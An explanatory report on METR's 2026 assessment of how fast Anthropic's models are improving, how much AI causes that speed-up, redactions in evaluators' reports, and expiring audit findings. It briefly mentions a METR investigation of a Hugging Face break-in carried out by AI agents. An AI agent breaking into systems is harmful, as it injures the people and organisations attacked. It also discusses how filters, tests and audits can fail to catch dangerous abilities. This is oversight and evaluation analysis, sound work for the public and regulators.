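METR directly assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

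Mowshowitz quotes METR's own, longer list of what it saw. It includes measurements from the main training run and from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards success on practice tasks. It also includes the computing power used in each area, scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model.

This was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

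The team member who had been in talks about a job at Anthropic turned down the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff was especially useful because it let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

### How a ratio of slopes becomes a speed-up

No single test can track several years of progress, because older models fail nearly all of the hard tests and newer models pass nearly all of the easy ones. METR therefore used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many models and tests on one scale.

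The method, called item response theory, resembles the one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model gets a number for its ability and every test question a number for its difficulty. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the equation for a similar index built from mathematics tests:

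chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Because many models have taken some of the same tests, a computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, even though no model has taken every test. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. That version shares few tests with the public index, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

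To detect acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time, fits one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and compares the slopes. If the scores had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one (invented figures), the later slope would be 1.9 times the earlier one.

METR's main estimate was 1.9, close to the 1.97 it had calculated from one indicator in Anthropic's private August report. The estimate is the ratio of Anthropic's rate of progress from October 2025 onwards to its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. At that ratio, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in nearly two.

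The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include or the assumptions behind the index.

One of those assumptions, about how the difficulty of the tasks is spread out, matters a great deal. The index has no natural unit like a metre or an hour, so the distance between two scores depends partly on that assumption. Suppose a new model solves 20 hard tasks that the previous one could not. If the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in ability could be enough. If some are far harder than others, the same result implies a large gain. The newest models are the ones solving the hardest tasks, so the assumption can change the recent slope much more than the earlier one. METR tried different assumptions and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about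 equally well.

An acceleration of 1.1 would be very small, so the index alone is not enough to show that Anthropic's pace has doubled. METR also had the evidence that Anthropic redacted and used it in its overall judgement.

METR got a ratio of 1.4, rather than 1.9, when it included models from all developers, and saw two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their earlier progress look faster than it was. The 1.4 is the better estimate under the first explanation, and the 1.9 under the second.

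Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump, with the same pace of progress before and after it. The internal models released to staff since then make that much harder to believe. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with one of its smaller models. An evaluator without inside access would have had a lower estimate and no good way to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in pace.

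Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Anthropic's threshold is 2 times, so it would have been well short of the threshold at the low end of that range and would have passed it some time ago at the high end. The estimate is good evidence that research has sped up, but it is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

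### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic's threshold is reached only if the pace at which its models improve doubles and it is plausible that AI caused the doubling, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. More computing power or other inputs could also have made the models improve faster.

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute, the obvious alternative explanation, does not account for the acceleration. The growth would have to be faster than before to make the later slope steeper, because compute was already growing in the earlier period and helped to produce the earlier slope.

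The effects of hiring, new ideas and AI's help are harder to separate. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, a figure it reached by judgement rather than calculation and describes as very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra says METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI were redacted.

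If AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, its own effect is smaller than the overall factor. A factor of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over the old pace, and 80 per cent of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives about 1.3.

AI still contributes mostly by helping people. METR reports that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

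**Computing power for experiments.** METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that trains models, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in computing power for experiments accounts for much of the acceleration METR attributed to AI. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, because otherwise their ideas will have to wait to be tested. Under Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses, doubling labour alone makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast. After allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

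Tadepalli infers the growth in experiments from Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what it did. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made them more useful, AI could reasonably get credit for the whole gain. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of more chips still matters for forecasting, because a company can copy an AI researcher almost instantly but has to wait and pay for chips. Tadepalli thinks this distinction strengthens the case for regulating the computing power used for research.

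**Whether 12 and 2 can both be right.** Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, but she calculates how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because they find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to speed up by more than a factor of 2 for total progress to double. For example, if methods used to provide half of all progress, they would have to improve 3 times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for the uncertainty about the doubling and AI's part in it.
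2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not speed up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, so researchers must be 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first. After several months of faster progress, they need a still larger gain to keep up the pace, perhaps 10.

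Ten is close to the twelvefold speed-up in the Slack polls. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, since every step involves a wide range and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower. But the calculation shows that a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company.

The calculation depends on the claim Tadepalli disputes. If computing power for experiments had sped up as much as labour, researchers would need to be only 2 to 3 times as fast at step 2. Anthropic's staff would then probably be overestimating their own gains, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial.

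### Reasons to doubt the doubling

A company that had been falling behind could seem to speed up just by catching up. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high, and the lower ratio for all developers is consistent with this. If the later slope was the same in both calculations, the industry's models had been improving about 36 per cent faster than Anthropic's in the earlier period (1.9 ÷ 1.4 = 1.36). The difference matters for forecasts because catching up ends when the company draws level, whereas help from AI could keep growing.

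METR is less likely to have picked a period that was slow for AI in general. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, a month after METR's earlier period started. METR was therefore comparing Anthropic's recent pace with a time when the industry was already moving quickly.

In 2024 the rate of progress on the index nearly doubled across the industry, although AI was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the time. Epoch AI associates the acceleration with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. New training methods can evidently speed up progress this much without AI doing much of the research. An acceleration on the index therefore doesn't show that AI caused it, and METR's conclusion about the cause has to depend on its other evidence.

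Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures. Those three focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes the tasks ideal for reinforcement learning. The fourth measure uses unusual programming problems and allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could have missed a change.

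Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that models do better on tests with checkable answers because developers train them for that, so doing better on them doesn't show that models are improving at the other things research requires. He describes an experiment in which AI agents received the research questions from human papers that were not yet public, then designed and ran their own studies, which the papers' authors graded. The agents could build the software they needed, but they did not respond well to feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

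(Salvaggio also writes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report. METR says it took no payment for the work, and his argument does not depend on this.)

The experiment is good evidence that AI could not take over research today, but much weaker evidence against METR's estimate. METR was mostly measuring researchers who use AI, and these researchers can choose the hypothesis and abandon a bad approach themselves. If AI makes the engineering nearly instant, research can speed up a lot even though the agents have poor judgement. The bottleneck formula gives the limit of this speedup, which exists because the judgement that AI cannot supply takes up a growing share of the remaining time.

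According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But choosing what to investigate could be one, and the public cannot tell how METR weighed it because Anthropic redacted the details.

METR's figure could also be too low. Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, so the newest models have little room to show improvement, and AI might be closer to automating research than the index suggests. The doubts about the slow baseline and the checkable tasks seem stronger than these, so a figure somewhat below 2 is perhaps more likely than one well above it, but the published evidence does not rule out either.

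### Data that could settle the disagreements

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. Several bear on the disputes about METR's estimate:

- **Division of computing power.** This would show how much goes to experiments and how quickly that share is growing.
- **Number of researchers.** If staff numbers grew unusually fast in the same months, hiring becomes a better explanation.
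- **Researchers' time.** Records of what people spend their days on would reveal which work AI has taken over and which now holds everything up.
- **Capital share.** This is the proportion of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers, and not on people. It should rise if AI is replacing human labour.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider it fairly easy for a company to track how it divides its computing power, its staff numbers and its capital share. Outsiders could start by estimating staff numbers and computing power from public sources. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry. The researchers warn that no measure is reliable by itself, because each can change for reasons unrelated to automation.

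Public revenue figures can mislead because the total for several companies can grow faster each year even when each company grows at a steady rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total would have sped up just because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of it.

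The dispute between METR and Tadepalli should be the easiest to resolve. Anthropic presumably knows how much computing power its researchers have used for experiments each month since early 2024. If that amount began to grow much faster at about the same time as the index did, Tadepalli is probably right that AI's share is below half. If it kept growing at the old rate, Tadepalli's objection largely fails, though hiring and new methods could still explain the index's faster growth. METR could make this comparison in its next assessment without publishing the underlying figures.

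A single tester could check whether Anthropic had a slow start by running all developers' older models on the same new tests, under the same conditions. If Anthropic's old models did better than their recorded scores, the original scores were too low and the acceleration is smaller than 1.9. If competitors' old models did worse on tests that no developer had seen, those models had probably been tuned to the old tests, and METR's figure for Anthropic would look more reliable. Later data will also help, because if Anthropic was catching up, its slope should fall back once it has drawn level with its competitors.

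A scale with a natural unit would remove much of the argument about difficulty. METR already measures models by how many hours the tasks they can complete would take a human. In its February progress report, METR said its tasks were already nearly saturated, so it would need much longer ones. It could add open-ended research problems marked by experts, which would also address Salvaggio's objection, but each would take a lot of the experts' time.

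The best evidence of whether a model causes research to speed up would come from an experiment inside the company. When Anthropic has a new internal model, it could give a randomly chosen half of its research teams access a month before the rest, then count how many improvements from each group ended up in the next training run. Every team would have the same employer, tests and roughly the same computing power, so a difference would be hard to explain except by the model. Teams share their discoveries, which would make the model's effect look smaller than it is, and a month may be too short to measure the effect on the slowest research.

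Anthropic would also have to slow down half of its researchers for a month, and a company racing its competitors will not like that. METR has suggested doing something similar on a smaller scale for its own surveys, by asking people what they would accept in return for losing AI for a month and then taking it away from some of them.

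## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

Anthropic probably holds most of the data that could settle the argument about the pace of its research, and METR has seen some of it. METR could publish its conclusions in November 2026, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Evidence that helps competitors

An ordinary audit can embarrass a company without teaching its rivals much. If an accountant proves that a chain of bakeries sold 20 per cent more bread, other bakers still don't learn how it did so. But to prove that AI is speeding up AI research, an evaluator has to rule out other explanations, such as extra chips or a new training method. That can mean showing how much computing power each stage of training used and how much it improved the models. Suppose a report revealed that one stage used a tenth of the computing power and produced half of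 the improvement (invented figures). A rival would know where to spend its money even if the report left out the method.

METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without giving away the secret.

There is also a safety argument for secrecy. If METR's report helped other companies speed up, everyone would have less time to prepare for more dangerous models. An evaluator that thinks AI is moving too fast therefore has its own reason to accept the cuts. But the same cuts also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, so an outsider can't tell which reason was behind a particular cut.

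The argument does not apply to most evidence about safety. Cotra wants companies to learn from one another's safety work, and says their researchers already read competitors' risk reports for ideas but find too little detail to copy. Companies mostly learn from what others publish because sharing privately with competitors is legally and socially awkward. A report on how a company monitors its AI agents helps rivals become safer, whereas details of an efficient training stage help them develop AI faster.

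A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. The person said this can lead to arguments and redactions.

### Leaks through the evaluators

An evaluator can also leak a secret without publishing it. Few people can do this work, so the same organisation may have inside access to several competing companies, and its staff may later work for one of them. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

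METR has tried to reduce this risk with rules it described in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

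The rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as a calendar event's name on a meeting-room display or a bet on a public prediction market. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because if they did so whenever it was true, their silence about another model would reveal that METR had access to it.

These precautions don't make METR's computers safe from attack. METR (2026) counted the two attacks on its systems in 2026 as near-misses. In one, the attackers tried an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. The companies' concern is therefore reasonable, particularly because an attacker who broke into one evaluator might get the secrets of several developers.

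Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed two further precautions, one of which would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be a modest burden if it applied to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have examined four companies in the same month, as it did in the spring, and it would be hard to compare companies' safeguards.

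The other idea, having company employees observe the evaluators at work, could do more damage. Staff worried about a manager's decision are unlikely to tell an evaluator while a colleague is listening. The company would also learn what the evaluators suspected before they had finished investigating.

### What the companies said and what they asked for

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Some people were skeptical of the offers. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for embedding evaluators at the two companies.

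Both companies privately asked for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Reuters published its story on 13 October, so publication did not cause this change, though its reporters may already have been asking questions. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October.

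The sources were anonymous, but the companies confirmed part of their account in their replies. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its work, because evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. But it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

New evaluators make mistakes, but a company that knows its models well could correct them by commenting on a draft, without a right to approve the final text. An evaluator on probation also has a strong reason to write a report that will end the probation. Anthropic's approval right applies to the evaluators least able to resist it, and it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

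OpenAI told Reuters that it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts. That is better than a veto, but a small cut can matter more than a large one. Deleting the one number that supports a conclusion could do more harm than deleting ten pages about computer hardware.

The companies could have offered more. Stan writes that Reuters saw a contract, already in use at other companies, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without consent. Stan does not name the companies using it, and probably few developers would agree to such terms for their training methods.

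### The terms METR obtained

METR worked for Anthropic under several sets of terms in 2026, and they did not become equally generous at once.

| Work by METR | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, published in May | Refuse permission to use its non-public information, or withdraw unannounced before giving permission | Whether missing information was important to the conclusions |
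| Review of the misalignment section, published in October | Veto the review or remove any part of it | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
| Assessment of research pace, published in November | Remove any non-public information | That Anthropic had removed evidence, and whether the findings depended on it significantly |
| Reports by the embedded team that started in October | Remove information in narrow, predefined categories, with no veto | That Anthropic had removed something, whether it mattered, and whether METR thought the removal was justified |

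If an evaluator could not say whether a cut mattered, readers of a thinly supported conclusion could not tell whether the evaluator had been careless or the company had removed the evidence. The right to say so also gives a company that wants to reassure the public a reason not to redact, because few people will trust a finding of low risk if the evaluator adds that the main evidence is missing.

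But redactions can help the company by making an alarming finding easier to dismiss. Tadepalli argued that extra computing power for experiments explained much of Anthropic's acceleration, but could not examine METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI. METR may or may not have had a good answer in the redacted evidence.

The contract may also matter less than the subject. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review under the harshest terms in the table, yet Anthropic removed nothing and asked only for minor changes. Under the milder terms of the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. The October review was lighter and probably contained fewer secrets, but it was also about misalignment, and information about that is less useful to a rival than details of training. The better terms given to METR's embedded team may therefore make little difference when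 it writes about the pace of research, especially since Anthropic's narrow categories include details of how it builds its models.

### What readers could check in November

METR put a statement about the redactions at the top of its assessment and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This showed readers roughly how much of each conclusion they had to take on trust.

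| METR's conclusion | What readers could examine | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before | The estimates from the capabilities index, and how they changed under other assumptions | Many of the internal tests behind the index, and other evidence that METR weighed |
| AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration | The figure, and METR's warning that it was a very uncertain judgement | METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI |
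| No obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
| Anthropic's August risk report made its pace sound further from a doubling than Anthropic privately thought | The public wording, and sentences that METR quoted from the private version | The rest of the private version |

The last row counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had the right to remove the embarrassing private sentences, but it let METR quote them. It also let METR say that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold in July. If Anthropic had redacted mainly to protect its reputation, it would surely have removed these first. The pattern fits its stated aim of keeping useful information from other developers, although nobody outside the company can check whether each cut was necessary for that.

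The bottleneck analysis is probably the most serious loss, because it bears on how fast research will go next. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together, so the missing pages might not settle the matter.

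METR published much more about its August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, including an appendix on methods, but withheld the prompts and code it used. Cotra thinks that anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. She wants readers to be able to judge the difficult scientific questions themselves and to have to trust an evaluator only not to lie.

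That standard would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If all the difficult evidence is missing, a lenient evaluator and a demanding one can publish reports that look much the same, and a company can hire the lenient one without anybody noticing. METR's November assessment could not meet the standard on its most important points, so readers have to rely on METR's reputation, though this is no reason to think it was lenient.

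Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee in a letter on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. On the redactions, she wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." She called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

Anthropic's agreement adds a little weight to the findings, since a company might be expected to deny that its research is approaching a danger level it set itself. But Anthropic is also trying to attract investors, who may be pleased to hear that its research has doubled in speed, so agreeing is not entirely against its interests.

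### Letting more people check

Several proposals would let somebody other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence. They differ in who gets to see it.

| Proposal | Who could check | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Full report to the board | Directors | Whether managers were ignoring or playing down a finding |
| Full report to a regulator or parliament | Officials or legislators | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion, if they have expert help |
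| Second evaluator | Another expert organisation | METR's reasoning, and whether the redactions were justified |
| Subpoena | Members of Congress and their staff | The report and the company's other internal records |
| Tiered disclosure | Approved researchers, with more detail for officials | As much of the evidence as their level allows |
| Delayed publication | Anyone, but later | Whether the evaluator's past judgement was sound |
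| Proof without disclosure | Anyone | Whether a stated calculation on hidden data gave the stated result |

A company could give its board the evaluator's full report immediately, in confidence, with almost no risk of a leak. Directors could then compare what managers told them with what the evaluator found. But they would be a much weaker check on the company itself, because they generally share its interest in keeping secrets and staying ahead of competitors.

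Officials don't have that interest, and the British committee is testing whether Anthropic will trust legislators with the report. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the whole report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). In a letter of 4 December, White refused to provide the report or the missing information, and gave one general reason for all the redactions: the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers.

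Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger than Anthropic's. Anthropic's reason for not publishing the report, that rivals could copy its training methods, explains its refusal to show the committee only if it expects a leak. Anthropic could reasonably fear one, since members of Parliament are not used to guarding technical secrets, but it did not say so. The members would also need help understanding the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could read the report for them and tell them whether the evidence supported METR's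 conclusions.

In the United States, CAISSI would be the obvious reader. But PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes its staff reporting informally to the White House, so a company might worry that political officials would see its secrets.

A second evaluator could read METR's full text and tell the public whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusions and whether Anthropic had cut more than it needed to. METR has already reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's own reports. For the 2025 pilot, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the redactions. It did the same in March 2026 for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

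A second evaluator should, however, be free to comment on anything left out, whether or not the company calls it a redaction. When METR (2026) reviewed the February section on automated research, it noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on specific redactions. The section relied heavily on non-public evidence that Anthropic had left out, and METR did not review whether the omission was appropriate. A second evaluator would also be one more place from which secrets could leak, and Anthropic should not choose one because it expects agreement.

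The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally compel the company to provide documents or testimony. Mowshowitz supports the idea. He wants Congress to obtain the full report and to find out what Amodei and the company know and really think, which Congress could not learn from METR's report alone.

A subpoena does not depend on the company's goodwill, and it would reach evidence that METR never asked for. But legislators would decide what the public learned. They could publish material that helped Anthropic's competitors, or withhold findings that were inconvenient to their party. A subpoena would also show only one company at one time, and Congress would have to issue another to find out what had changed. Subpoenas are better suited to a dispute like this one than to routine supervision.

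Tiered disclosure would give different readers different levels of access, so that findings would not have to be either published or hidden. The public might get the conclusions and a list of what was left out, approved researchers might read the training measurements in a secure room, and a regulator might see everything. If the company approves the researchers, it can keep out the people most likely to disagree. An outside body would have to exclude anyone who works for a competitor or expects to, which would rule out many of the best-qualified readers.

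Delayed disclosure would be simpler to arrange. A contract could make each redaction expire after, say, 18 months unless the company persuaded an outside body to extend it. Details of training in October 2026 will probably be worth much less to a rival in the spring of 2028, particularly if AI research keeps accelerating. The disclosure would come too late to inform decisions about the models METR examined. But METR would know, while writing, that experts would eventually check its reasoning, and the company would know that they would see any needless redaction.

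**Proof without disclosure.** For some facts, nobody else needs to see the evidence at all. Take the claim that Anthropic's later rate of progress was 1.9 times the earlier one. Anthropic could let outsiders check the calculation in four steps:

1. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of its table of test results and dates. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered a single number in the table, but it does not reveal the numbers.
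2. Outsiders write a program that calculates the rate of progress in each period and divides one by the other.
3. The program runs on the table inside a secure enclave, like the one in AVERI's test of a Google model. Alternatively, Anthropic runs it and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation is right without showing the data.
4. Outsiders receive only the ratio, with proof that it came from the fingerprinted table.

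METR's ratio depended heavily on how it did the analysis, and at present its critics can only argue about which version is best. With this method, a sceptic could submit a version based on their own assumptions and see the result. Anthropic would have to limit the number of attempts, because enough results might allow somebody to work out the scores.

The method cannot show that the table is honest or complete. A company could leave out its strongest internal model before making the fingerprint, and the calculation would still pass every check. Someone with access, such as METR's embedded team, would have to compare the table with the company's records and vouch for it. There is also no program that can check METR's judgement of how much of the acceleration AI caused, so another expert would have to read the same evidence.

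## How long an audit finding stays valid

The figures in METR's November assessment describe Anthropic as it was between August and October, and the company has kept changing since then. This would be true even if Anthropic let everyone check every figure.

A finding about a past event, such as that a monitor was off on 3 September, never goes out of date. A finding that a model can do something dangerous also lasts fairly well, because a model rarely loses an ability unless its developer retrains it or adds a filter. The findings that expire are mostly reassurances that a model cannot do something or that a safeguard is good enough.

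An audit might correctly find that a model cannot break into a well-defended company network, but that finding could be false a month later if the developer has since trained the model further or given it a better program for scanning networks.

More computing power can have the same effect, because it allows more attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If every attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If a model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who makes ten attempts will almost certainly see no successes, but somebody who makes 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Mowshowitz quotes a rough guess by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies can run their models with about 10,000 times as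 much computing power as the public. The true chances of success could be much lower, since a model may fail every time for the same reason.

A company can also make a finding false by using the model differently. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol to the public with filters against hacking, but switched them off for the July tests to measure hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator could have tested the public version and honestly called it safe, but that finding would have been wrong for the same model running without filters inside OpenAI.

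### Twelve weeks at twice the pace

METR began its work at Anthropic on 12 August and published its assessment on 5 November, about 12 weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice its former pace, it made as much progress in that time as it previously would have in 24 weeks. The equivalent would be about 16 weeks at 1.3 times the former pace, the low end of METR's range, and 36 weeks at 3 times.

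This is the age of METR's oldest evidence. The newest was about a week old, because METR kept working at Anthropic until 29 October. In addition, METR's main finding was about a rate, so it stays true until the rate changes.

Findings about particular models go out of date faster. On the same day in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. By then, 16 weeks had passed, which at the doubled pace brought as much progress as 32 weeks had before, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1.

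An evaluator could use the same arithmetic to set an expiry date:

time until a finding expires = margin ÷ pace

The margin is the distance between the model and a dangerous level of capability, measured in weeks of progress at the earlier pace. If progress is twice as fast, a 24-week margin lasts only 12 weeks, so the finding from a 12-week assessment could expire on the day it is published. A 40-week margin would last 20 weeks, leaving readers 8 weeks to use the finding.

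Nobody can measure the margin or the pace well. With METR's range for the pace, a 24-week margin could last 8 to 18 weeks. Experts have also predicted the pace poorly. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and an auditor who assumed 1.2 would have let the same finding stand for 20 weeks. It seems wiser to assume the fast end of the range and accept that some findings will expire sooner than they need to.

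### Making findings expire

Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the four AI Assurance Levels, want audits to be "living assessments, not stale PDFs". Their plan has five parts:

1. The auditor writes down the conditions under which the finding holds.
2. The finding expires automatically when a condition fails or a time limit runs out.
3. Once or twice a year, the auditor looks deeply at things that change slowly, such as how managers make safety decisions and how well the company guards its models.
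4. Particular events, such as a training run, a release or an incident, prompt an extra review.
5. Software continuously watches the things that change fastest, such as the model's settings and behaviour, and raises an alert when they move outside the limits that the auditor certified.

Anthropic tried an early version of the first part in its 2025 pilot report. According to METR, the company argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. For the invented finding about company networks, the conditions might look like this:

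| Subject | Condition | How somebody would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No further training | The model file's digital fingerprint changes |
| Tools | No new tools, memory or internet access | Automatic comparison of settings |
| Computing budget | At most 100 attempts at one target | Usage records |
| Safeguards | Hacking filter switched on | Automatic test requests every hour |
| Use | Customers only, no internal research | Access records and staff interviews |
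| Time | Expires after 12 weeks | The calendar |

Automatic expiry matters most because it requires the company to show that a finding still applies. Without it, the company can keep quoting an old finding until a critic shows that it no longer holds, and critics rarely have the evidence. The certificate could drop to a lower grade while the auditor checks, so that a small change to the system would not immediately invalidate a year's work.

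Other industries already do something similar. Companies with an information security certificate must keep their protections running and fix weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation organisation must apply for an amended certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

AI developers change their systems often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new audit. Accountants often treat an error of 5 per cent of profit as large enough to matter, but no equivalent rule of thumb exists for an AI system's ability to do research or break into computers. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend all year reviewing trivial changes, and a company might postpone a security fix to keep its certificate. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to warn auditors of coming changes, and auditors not to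 overreact to them.

Part of the continuous monitoring may start soon. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor these figures. A sudden rise in AI's share of the research would be a good reason to stop relying on a three-month-old estimate of the pace of development, though it would not prove that anything was dangerous. The figures would be less useful for spotting a new hacking ability, which might appear without changing any of them.

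### What should trigger a new review

The fourth part of the plan depends on choosing the right events. Four are obvious candidates.

| Trigger | When it can first fire | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Misses efficiently trained models, and old models with new tools |
| Jump in test scores | After somebody has run the tests | Depends on the choice of tests and scale |
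| First internal use | Before staff rely on the model | Companies make many internal versions, and "use" is hard to define |
| Serious incident | After harm or a near miss | Comes late, and somebody has to notice the incident |

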